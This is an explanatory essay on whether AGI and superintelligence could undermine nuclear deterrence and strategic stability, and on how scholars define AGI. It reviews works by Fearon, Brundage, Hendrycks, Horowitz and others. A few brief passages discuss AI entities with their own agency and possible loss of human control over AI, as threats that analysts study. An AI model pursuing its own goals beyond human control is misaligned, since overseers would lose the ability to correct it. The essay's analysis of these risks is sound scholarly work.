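# Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence in the Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability

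## What do deterrence and strategic stability mean, and why might AGI matter to them?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking, or from pressing demands too far, by keeping the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Analysts judge how safe a nuclear rivalry is by its strategic stability, a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first. Both ideas depend on the assumption that no state has the technology to find, disable or shoot down another's entire arsenal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, became part of the subject because some analysts think it could overturn that assumption.

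In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that policy discussions of AGI "routinely begin" by likening its impact to that of nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks the comparison is wrong, at least for military advantage. Readers need a few Cold War concepts to follow this disagreement.

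### The forces that retaliate

A threat to retaliate deters only if the means to carry it out would survive the attack. Theorists therefore care less about the number of warheads than about a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. If two states both have this ability, a first strike would be suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, put it in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. "Unacceptable" is a judgement about what the other side's leaders could bear, and no agreed number of destroyed cities defines it.

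Governments protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. Silos are underground launch tubes of concrete and steel. Rivals usually know where they are, so governments harden them to withstand all but close hits and build many of them, which forces an attacker to land an accurate warhead near each one. Submarines hide underwater, where they can stay for months at a time. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but they can disperse or take off on warning, and unlike missiles, they can turn back.

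The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, a combination known as the triad. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which American governments ruled out because they expected the public to object. China's posture is changing fastest. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores the vast majority apart from their launchers, yet it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

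All of these weapons depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attacks and pass on launch orders. NC3 includes early-warning satellites and radars, command posts, and radio links to submerged submarines. If a state's missiles survive an attack but its command network does not, it may be unable to retaliate in time, or at all. Some governments plan for this. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the crew can no longer reach the government.

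Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and military forces rather than its cities. Its extreme form is the disarming, or "splendid", first strike, which destroys or disables so much of a rival's arsenal that no serious retaliation follows. A government that fears such a strike may adopt launch on warning, a policy of retaliating when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This protects its silo-based missiles but leaves leaders only minutes to decide, on evidence that may be false. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

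### Stability and escalation

Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation has an incentive to strike first. If two states each kept all their bombers on a few known airfields, both would know in a crisis that whoever attacked first would win, and each would know that the other knew it too. War could then start even if neither state wanted it.

Arms-race stability exists when, in the years between crises, neither rival has much reason to build more weapons, or new kinds of weapon, to keep its deterrent working. Fearon illustrates how it erodes with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that Russia developed, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had restricted them. Arms-race stability can conflict with crisis stability. Poseidon arguably makes Russian retaliation more certain, which should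 calm a crisis, but it also adds to the arms race.

Conflicts can also escalate towards nuclear use without either condition obviously failing, and analysts classify this escalation by what the leaders intended. Escalation is deliberate when a leader chooses it, for instance by using a single nuclear weapon to halt a war that is going badly. Governments prepare for this. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes the US under secretary of war for policy, Elbridge Colby, saying in August 2026 that Washington would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" in case a conventional war between great powers turned nuclear.

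Inadvertent escalation starts when a leader acts deliberately but does not intend the act's effect on the other side's nuclear calculations. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear-related roles. Pakistan could have read the strikes as the start of a campaign against its deterrent. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, so the case illustrates only the risk. SIPRI considers the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, especially missiles, one of the two most destabilising developments in current arsenals.

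Accidental escalation can result from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act, without any decision to escalate. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack, and stood down.

### The nuclear revolution

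In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of why a secure second strike matters so much more than an army. Schelling thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, not because of the size of the explosion. For most of history, a government whose army was undefeated could keep its population fairly safe. Now its army can win every battle and still be unable to protect the capital from nuclear attack.

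Military strength therefore gives a state less influence than it used to. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment attributes to Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis the view that contests between nuclear states depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on the balance of power. The side that cares more, and will run a higher risk of nuclear war, tends to get its way. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits to what the United States can extract from Russia on issues Russian leaders consider vital.

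Fearon has a good image for the change. War between great powers used to be a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill settled the result, and a strong wrestler could throw a weaker one even if the weaker one cared more. Between nuclear powers it becomes an auction. The bids are risks. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still put its forces on alert, strike a base, or set off one weapon, and each step raises the chance that both sides lose cities. Eventually somebody drops out. (Unlike an auction of paintings, this one makes the loser pay as well, since both sides bear the risk while the bidding lasts.)

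Suppose a state values the thing in dispute at *V* and would suffer damage *C* in a nuclear exchange. Standing firm leads to the exchange with probability *p* and otherwise wins the dispute, while yielding gains nothing. Standing firm is then the better choice as long as *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*), a threshold that doesn't include tanks or national income. If *C* is 99 times *V*, the state will accept up to a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. If something cuts *C* to 9 times *V*, it will accept up to 10 per cent. This simple model leaves out the possibility that leaders misjudge *p*, which accounts for much of the real danger, but it shows that the argument over AGI is mostly about *C*, the damage a state would suffer.

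Fearon uses North Korea to show how far the logic of nuclear deterrence extends. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not noticeably helped the United States make the Kim government stop its weapons programme.

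North Korea is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It had an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul, and Fearon concedes in a footnote that Seoul is dangerously exposed to a conventional barrage. The nuclear revolution also does not abolish war. Fearon expects the risk of nuclear use to rise with how much the two sides care about the stakes, and names Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places where they have cared a great deal.

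If this account is right, deterrence limits what a state can gain from a lead in AI. Winter-Levy argues that as long as deterrence holds, even very large economic and military gains from AI will not let one nuclear state dominate another. If AI breaks deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce its rivals in ways no state can now.

### Nuclear relations in 2026

The question arises at a bad time for arms control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) notes that this left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. Russia offered to keep the limits in place, but the US government wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее»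 стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Kristensen and Korda now have to estimate figures that the two governments used to declare under the treaty. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons, ended without consensus for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China and Russia afterwards released a declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war should never be fought, as AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) reports. An analyst in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) points out that China avoided committing itself to three-way nuclear negotiations.

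Meanwhile, the United States is building Golden Dome, a national missile defence that Trump ordered in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the plan its commander outlined in September. By 2028, a first stage would link existing systems to defend against attacks by smaller hostile states and against "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technologies such as directed energy. The general in charge puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty for a shield that does everything the president's order demands. These may well be estimates for different systems, and the cheaper one looks much less able to stop a large Russian or Chinese salvo. But Russian and Chinese planners have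 to think about 2035 and beyond, and they cannot be sure which system they will face.

### AI in 2026

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognising missile launches in sensor data. AGI would handle most cognitive work, though authors disagree about the exact threshold, and superintelligence would be vastly better than humans at nearly all of it. A fast takeoff is a transition, over months or a few years, from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy treat whether this will happen as the main uncertainty in the subject, because a rival with ten years to improve its defences is in a very different position from one with ten months.

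By December 2026 the strongest public models work as agents that pursue a goal through many steps, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether this already amounts to AGI depends on the definition. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, cited in Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warning that the automation of AI research could be close. Automated research is the mechanism most people have in mind when they talk about a fast takeoff. As far as outsiders can tell, nuclear forces use AI more modestly. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI in NC3 mainly does support jobs such as predictive maintenance, training simulation and routine monitoring. Arms Control Association describes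 the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into command systems to process more information faster. Both descriptions could be true if the first covers present use and the second covers ambitions, but secrecy makes it hard to say more.

### Three ways to undo a second strike

For AI to change the terms of the nuclear auction, it would have to shrink the damage that one side expects to suffer in retaliation. Lalwani distinguishes three routes:

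1. Destroying the forces. The attacker locates all of the rival's nuclear weapons, submarines and mobile launchers included, and eliminates them in a disarming first strike.
2. Disabling command. The attacker cripples the rival's NC3, by cyberattack or by force, so that crews with working missiles never receive an order to fire.
3. Intercepting the missiles that survive. The attacker builds defences good enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

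An attacker can combine a first strike, disruption of the command network, and missile defense. The first two reduce the number of missiles that interceptors must stop, because some missiles are destroyed and others never receive a launch order.

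## How do security studies define AGI and superintelligence, and what happens when they leave them out?

The claim that AGI could find a submarine, jam a launch order and shoot down a warhead means little without a definition of AGI, because these are very different tasks. The officials who would have to plan for AGI get no consistent account of it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that draws on interviews with national security leaders, quotes the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan on decision-makers who hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

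Analysts approach the definition of AGI and superintelligence in four ways. Some compare the AI with people, and some define it by how it would change the balance of power. Others leave the term undefined, or leave AGI out altogether and study the AI that militaries can use now. This choice often determines their conclusion about deterrence before they consider any evidence.

### Two literatures that met late

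Superintelligence came into the discussion from philosophy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He used a separate term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. In his view, whether superintelligence would bring such a lead depended mostly on how fast the takeoff went and how far behind the nearest rival was. Later authors who conflate the two ideas have caused a good deal of confusion.

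Nuclear specialists started with specific uses of AI. For *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND held workshops with nuclear and AI experts and looked ahead to 2040. They focused mainly on tasks such as tracking mobile missile launchers or advising commanders, and concluded that an adversary's beliefs about AI could matter as much as what the AI could do. SIPRI published a series of studies on machine learning in early warning, command and weapons in 2019 and 2020, and more in 2024 and 2025. Superintelligence is at most a marginal topic in this work, which Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists among the main studies of the subject.

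AGI entered policy debate in Washington around 2024. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. In November a congressional commission recommended a race to build AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Attitudes in military circles changed too. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, recalls that strategists could until recently "chortle and snort" while somebody showed the AI futurists out.

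Some security scholars would like to exclude AGI and superintelligence from their analysis again. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and thinks much of it is bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. By contrast, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, complain that scholars of international relations have studied narrow AI almost exclusively and have hardly begun to study potentially transformative AI.

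### Ten works side by side

The editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues did not give contributors a definition of AGI. They observed afterwards that most chapters describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. Despite this overlap, the chapters differ considerably. Besides Fearon, the contributors include the political scientist Sarah Kreps, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Karl Mueller of RAND. Their dates for AGI's arrival range from 2027 to about 2055, and Fearon's argument does not depend on one.

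| Work | Term | Definition | Assumed arrival | Conclusion about stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | AGI | Autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across several cognitive domains; a "cognitive infrastructure" | 15 to 30 years away; precursors sooner | The long, murky approach is the danger; a quick and visible one could steady rivals |
| Brundage | Claims to need neither AGI nor superintelligence | For the forecast only: AI does almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | "Digital-only" AGI and superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Unrestrained competition probably leads to an international crisis or worse |
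| Fearon | AGI, as a label for everything from current models to superintelligence | Computers doing what until recently only humans could do, or what humans cannot do | None needed | Nuclear powers stay vulnerable to each other |
| Mueller | AGI | Better than humans at a broad range of complex tasks, and able to improve itself | Not before the 2030s, then more than a few years to spread | Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its real progress |
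| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superintelligence | Vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | The coming years, without a date | A bid for monopoly is destabilising; the threat of sabotage could restrain it |
| Zweibelson | AGI, as a synonym for superintelligence | Greatly exceeds humans in all useful domains | A decade or less | Overturns deterrence, and might provoke a nuclear first strike before it arrives |
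| Pruet and colleagues | Frontier AI | Systems capable of "broad, complex cognitive labor" | No prediction | Open, until developers resolve some technical unknowns |
| Horowitz | AI use cases, without AGI | Machines doing tasks that people used to think required human intelligence | Present and near-term uses | Depends on how far states trust their second strike |
| Lindsay | AGI | One system that exceeds humans in all cognitive areas | Almost certainly never | Hype, bad organisation and a financial crash are the likelier dangers |
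| Rendall and colleagues | AGI and superintelligence | AGI: most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans; superintelligence: far beyond that | Within a few decades, possibly much sooner | A race risks defeat, war and loss of human control |

How authors define AGI predicts their conclusions rather better than when they expect it to arrive. The expected dates have no simple relationship to the conclusions. Brundage and Zweibelson expect AGI soon and are alarmed, while Kreps expects it late and is alarmed by the wait. Fearon offers a reassuring argument that is meant to hold whenever AGI arrives.

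### Comparing AI with people

Most of these definitions compare AI with humans. Their major advantage is that they don't mention war. If superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, then whether it could find a rival's submarines is an open question that researchers can investigate.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must match people at most tasks, nearly all or all, and on which people it must match. Rendall and colleagues choose the most competent humans, while Mueller says only "humans". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines superintelligence by performance in every cognitive field.

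These differences in definition can make forecasts seem to disagree more than they do. Brundage forecasts AGI for computer-based work by the end of 2027. Lindsay, whose definition requires AI to outperform people in every area, puts the chance of AGI at about zero, both by 2027 and by 2041. If AI in 2028 did nearly all desk work better than people but remained poor at a handful of things that people do easily, both could claim to have been right. They would still disagree, since Lindsay thinks computers lack the kind of judgement that command in war requires, but the two forecasts don't measure that disagreement.

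Forecasts have the same problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. An essay in Lawfare cites AI researchers who gave even odds on the full automation of labour only in the 2100s. Both figures appear to come from the same survey, whose organisers asked some people about tasks and others about occupations, and this difference in wording moved the forecast by more than half a century. The answers are also old. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect AGI within ten years, and that a few think it is already here. The Lawfare essay points out that even a ten-year delay changes what governments ought to do.

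Human-level intelligence is an odd standard for judging AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, since even a very clever person can't find a submarine in the North Atlantic by reasoning alone. The claim that a human-level AI could disarm Russia needs further assumptions about how many copies would run and how fast they would work. Zweibelson suggests that once an AI can write a doctoral dissertation as good as a student's, a thousand copies could write a thousand in a month, then use what they learned to build better AI. This might speed up weapons research enormously, but the definition of AGI doesn't guarantee that it would, or that factories and navies would turn the research into weapons.

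Defining AI systems by their generality can also miss a threat. An AI that could only recognise the faint traces of submerged submarines would be narrow by any definition, but it could weaken a country's ability to launch a second strike more than a highly capable general system with no sensors.

### Defining AI by its power to dominate

Some writers take a shortcut and treat dominance as part of what AGI is. The reasoning, set out in full, goes like this:

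1. AGI is AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over every rival.
2. An advantage is decisive only if it includes safety from nuclear retaliation.
3. Therefore AGI ends nuclear deterrence.

This argument is valid, but we learn nothing from it about submarines or missiles. The only uncertainty left is whether anything fitting its first line will ever exist. If someone builds an extraordinarily capable AI and Russia can still retaliate, a defender of the argument can reply that the AI wasn't really AGI.

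Zweibelson's article formally defines AGI by comparison with humans, much as Bostrom does, but within a few pages it treats AGI as the ultimate asymmetric weapon and says a state without it could never regain military parity. The article's threshold is too low to support that conclusion. It considers AGI close once an AI can write one dissertation as good as a human's. AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics, which would earn a doctorate anywhere, but nobody has suggested that this made Russian submarines easier to find. Zweibelson could answer that the dissertation only marks the start of very rapid progress, and that no AI yet does such work in every discipline. Those are fair points, but the prediction of rapid progress then needs a careful argument, especially since Zweibelson thinks some governments might consider a nuclear first strike if a rival were close to AGI.

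Hendrycks and colleagues are more careful to separate the definition of superintelligence, which rests on comparison with humans, from its strategic effects. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance itself. They suggest it could consist of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, the ability to pinpoint mobile launchers, or a missile defence that stops retaliation. Sceptics can examine each of these separately, which is a big improvement. The argument that superintelligence would lead to a monopoly is still weak. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that sole possession might make a state as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, but the Aztecs had no means of striking Spain, whereas a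 nuclear-armed state could retaliate against its rival's cities.

A definition by strategic effect is useful for some questions. Military planners often assume the worst capability and work out how everyone would behave if it existed. Whether China would attack American data centres to prevent a monopoly depends on whether Chinese leaders expect one, which no test of an AI's cognitive ability can show. Assuming such a capability does no harm as long as the author labels it an assumption and doesn't later present it as a finding.

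Fearon describes the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as "more of a placeholder than a definition" and argues that it would be more productive to ask what such an AI could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

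The point about viruses is sound, but it only partly answers Fearon, whose doubts about a disarming strike rest on the complexity of the task and the impossibility of testing it. A clear definition would not remove those doubts. The point is a stronger objection to Fearon on loss of control, where Fearon admits to having no considered view. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. If so, this undermines confident predictions that deterrence will fail just as much as it undermines Fearon's position.

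### Leaving the term open

Brundage finds that AGI and superintelligence "mean so many things to so many people" that the terms are of doubtful use, and claims to do without them. Brundage argues that competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, and that the damage grows as AI gets better. This argument applies to AI of almost any strength, but its urgency comes from the forecast that by 2027 AI will be able to do almost every valuable task done on a computer. That forecast in effect defines the AI Brundage has in mind, and the definition is quite a good one because one could check whether AI had met it.

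Fearon leaves the term open for a different reason. If even superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear state, neither could anything weaker, so the argument does not need a line between AI and AGI. A broad definition suits this kind of negative claim, but the argument must then hold for the most capable system anyone can coherently describe. Fearon concedes one large exception, AI that could control minds.

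Leaving AGI undefined works much less well for positive claims such as "AGI will be destabilising", which might be true of AI that runs a cyberattack and false of AI that helps diplomats understand each other. Kreps has the second kind in mind, describing AGI as "not an artificial person" but a general-purpose engine for prediction and planning, which could simulate how a blockade or a sanctions package would play out. An AGI whose main job is forecasting naturally looks more reassuring than one whose main job is inventing weapons. Kreps does see a danger in loose language, since governments that cannot say what AGI is will struggle to judge how close a rival is to building it.

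Readers also interpret an undefined term through whatever picture they already have. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* identifies the usual picture as a single machine strategist that calculates faster and better than any human, and disputes that AGI would take this form. Pruet and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their scope to systems that plan, reason and coordinate. They exclude image recognition and the final stage of weapon targeting, and decline to predict timelines or end-states. As a result, they finish with a list of questions, such as when AI will accelerate militarily significant science and whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. The questions are good, but stopping there is also convenient for a company that sells the technology.

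### The case for leaving AGI out

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, deliberately excludes AGI, mainly because the meaning of "artificial intelligence" keeps changing. People once thought a computer would have to be intelligent to beat them at chess, but when one did, they called it programming. The same happened with Go. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this tendency to redefine AI as whatever computers cannot do yet. AGI is the extreme case of a term for capabilities that do not yet exist, and a theory of deterrence built on it would need revising every few years.

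The other reason is a lack of evidence. Horowitz thinks there is too little to measure even how present-day AI affects nuclear stability, because militaries have only begun to bring it into their nuclear systems. But analysts can at least describe a particular use, such as an algorithm that identifies missile launches, in terms of its training data, its error rate and the officer who has to decide whether to believe it. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly called it a malfunction. The system used no machine learning, so the case is not evidence about AGI, but analysts can learn a good deal from it about how people handle automated warnings.

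Petrov's case also fits an argument from Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on cyber and nuclear policy, warn that current AI could help to trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also focuses on people, though its title seems to contradict theirs. If this is where the danger lies, a government that waits for superintelligence before addressing it will act much too late.

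In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, September 2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that pursuing AGI could leave the United States behind in putting AI to use. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports their view that Washington and Silicon Valley have become entranced by superintelligence, while China has concentrated on steady improvement and wide adoption, especially in robotics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They expect AI's effects to depend on its long-term spread, which no single breakthrough would determine.

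Lindsay also warns about motives, since AI companies want investment and defence contractors can use the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory to sell expensive weapons. Lindsay further argues that one can derive any statement from a contradiction, and that the literature on AGI contains predictions of order and chaos, certainty and ignorance, all at once. The main example is a chapter by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who call AI both a key determinant of world order and a destabilising force. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since the same technology could stabilise one situation and upset another, and the chapter does include the qualification "if unmanaged". Lindsay's point is stronger against the literature as a whole, because anyone who takes the arrival date from one author, the definition from a second and the military effects from a third can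 reach almost any conclusion.

### What exclusion leaves out

Together these reasons make a strong case for studying specific uses, but they don't show that AGI won't matter, and some of Horowitz's own findings suggest how it could. Horowitz concludes that states confident in their second strike will take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that doubt it. This theory takes the state of the second strike as an input, but people fear that much stronger AI will weaken it. If it did, Horowitz's reasoning implies that the states with the most to lose would automate more and be less cautious. We can't learn from a study that leaves out AGI whether this will happen, or how quickly.

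Speed is the most serious omission. A theory in which officers learn over years how far to trust a system explains little about a takeoff that lasts ten months. Horowitz can't fairly be blamed for this, because the article explicitly sets the question aside, but for the same reason the article shouldn't be cited as evidence that rapid change is harmless.

AI's progress also causes problems for studies that leave AGI out. Horowitz excludes AGI to avoid speculation, and describes it as AI that can follow broad, nonspecific instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. As of December 2026, that description fits the agents that programmers use every day fairly well, though few people would say these agents meet stricter definitions of AGI. Read literally, Horowitz's exclusion now covers some products already on the market. Pruet and colleagues likewise observe that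 the boundary between specialised and general systems is blurring, because general models keep taking over specialised work.

Governments cannot always wait for evidence. A navy that orders a missile submarine today expects it to patrol for decades, so its planners are already relying on assumptions about what AI will be able to detect in the middle of the century. Rendall and colleagues are right that a field confined to narrow AI gives these planners little help. But as Horowitz would recognise, the remedy Rendall and colleagues propose is weak because hardly any of it can be tested yet.

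### How governments use the words

Officials are no more consistent than scholars. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote as a sign of the racing narrative. The commission defined AGI as a system that is as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equals ordinary people in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could have spent a great deal of money without knowing which kind of system it was funding.

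The White House mostly refers to AI rather than AGI. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes an executive order from the start of Donald Trump's second term on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump later said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues also quote. Neither statement specifies what there is to win, so a foreign government has to guess whether the United States wants, for example, to win the chatbot market or to escape nuclear retaliation.

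American defence law treats AGI and nuclear deterrence separately. The authorisation act for fiscal 2025 has a policy statement on AI and nuclear deterrence, which requires a human to take positive action to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons, however intelligent the AI is. The act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI as part of its work. Neither provision clearly covers the possibility that AI outside the chain of command might expose nuclear-armed submarines. Diplomacy has a similar gap. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a state could honour that promise while using AI to hunt for the other side's missiles.

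Chinese texts can be ambiguous in translation. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is sometimes translated as "artificial general intelligence", which sounds like a bid for superintelligence, and sometimes as "general-purpose AI", which sounds like industrial policy. Chinese military writers more often discuss "intelligentised" warfare. Some have also written of a battlefield "singularity", but the American analyst Elsa Kania explained in 2017 that they mean the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow, which fast automation would be enough to bring about. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence.

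Russia's 2019 national AI strategy mentions "universal (strong)" AI, which could solve varied problems as a human does, and treats it as a difficult scientific problem. Russian military writing is mostly about robots, reconnaissance and command systems. Even without any theory of superintelligence, Moscow can see AI as adding to the threat from American missile defences, the same worry that led it to develop Poseidon. Disbelief in AGI would therefore be only partly reassuring, although it would remove any reason to start a war over AGI itself.

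### Definitions with a score attached

AI researchers have tried to make the terms measurable. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system roughly matches or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" at least the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and superintelligence is superhuman performance over a wide range of tasks. The paper classes the chatbots of 2023 as general but only emerging, whereas a chess program can be superhuman but narrow.

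*A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, bases its definition on psychological research into human intelligence. AGI must match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60 per cent, with almost nothing for long-term memory storage. The choice of equal weights is subjective, and a total score can hide a severe weakness, but people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can at least refer to the same scores.

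Neither scale measures what a nuclear planner needs to know. An AI could score 100 per cent on the ten abilities and still be no more useful against a submarine than a well-educated adult. An AI with no long-term memory would score lower but might be excellent at breaking into computer networks. Morris and colleagues also deliberately grade what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. That is sensible for research, but deterrence depends on what an adversary has built, tested and deployed. The scales are still useful because they separate the question of how capable AI has become from the question of how it affects the balance of power.

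### RAND's five problems

Another approach is to start from the dangers and work back to the AI. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd did this in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a RAND paper that Fearon discusses at some length. AGI, they wrote, might:

1. give a large first-mover advantage to whoever suddenly acquires decisive "wonder weapons";
2. cause a systemic shift in the global balance of power;
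3. enable people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction;
4. lead to artificial entities with their own agency that threaten global security;
5. increase strategic instability.

Each of these needs a different sort of AI. To help an amateur make a pathogen, a system has to be good at biology and at giving instructions, but could be mediocre at everything else. A shift in the balance of power needs AI that raises output across a whole economy for years, whether or not it ever outperforms the best human minds. For artificial entities with their own agency, the important factors are how independently the AI acts and what goals it pursues, and a percentile score measures little of either. Strategic instability may need no new capability, because leaders' belief that a rival is about to acquire one can be enough. This is why Mueller cares more about beliefs than about the actual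 date.

Fearon ranks the items on the list by how much attention they deserve. Fearon judges wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. The power shift ranks low because, under the logic of the nuclear auction, even a richer rival cannot safely invade. Fearon thinks weapons in the hands of non-experts deserve more attention than they get, as does instability to some extent. Rendall and colleagues would move artificial entities to the top because they doubt that humans would remain in control at all.

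Of the items listed, wonder weapons bear most directly on the secure second strike, and analysts can examine them without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. A submarine's ability to stay hidden depends on its noise, the water around it and the sensors used to detect it, and an analyst can assess how AI of a stated ability would affect each.

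## Could a far more capable AI disarm a nuclear state?

AI would help with some of the tasks in a disarming first strike much more than with others. An attacker needs little help from AI against bombers, for example, because most sit on known airfields in peacetime.

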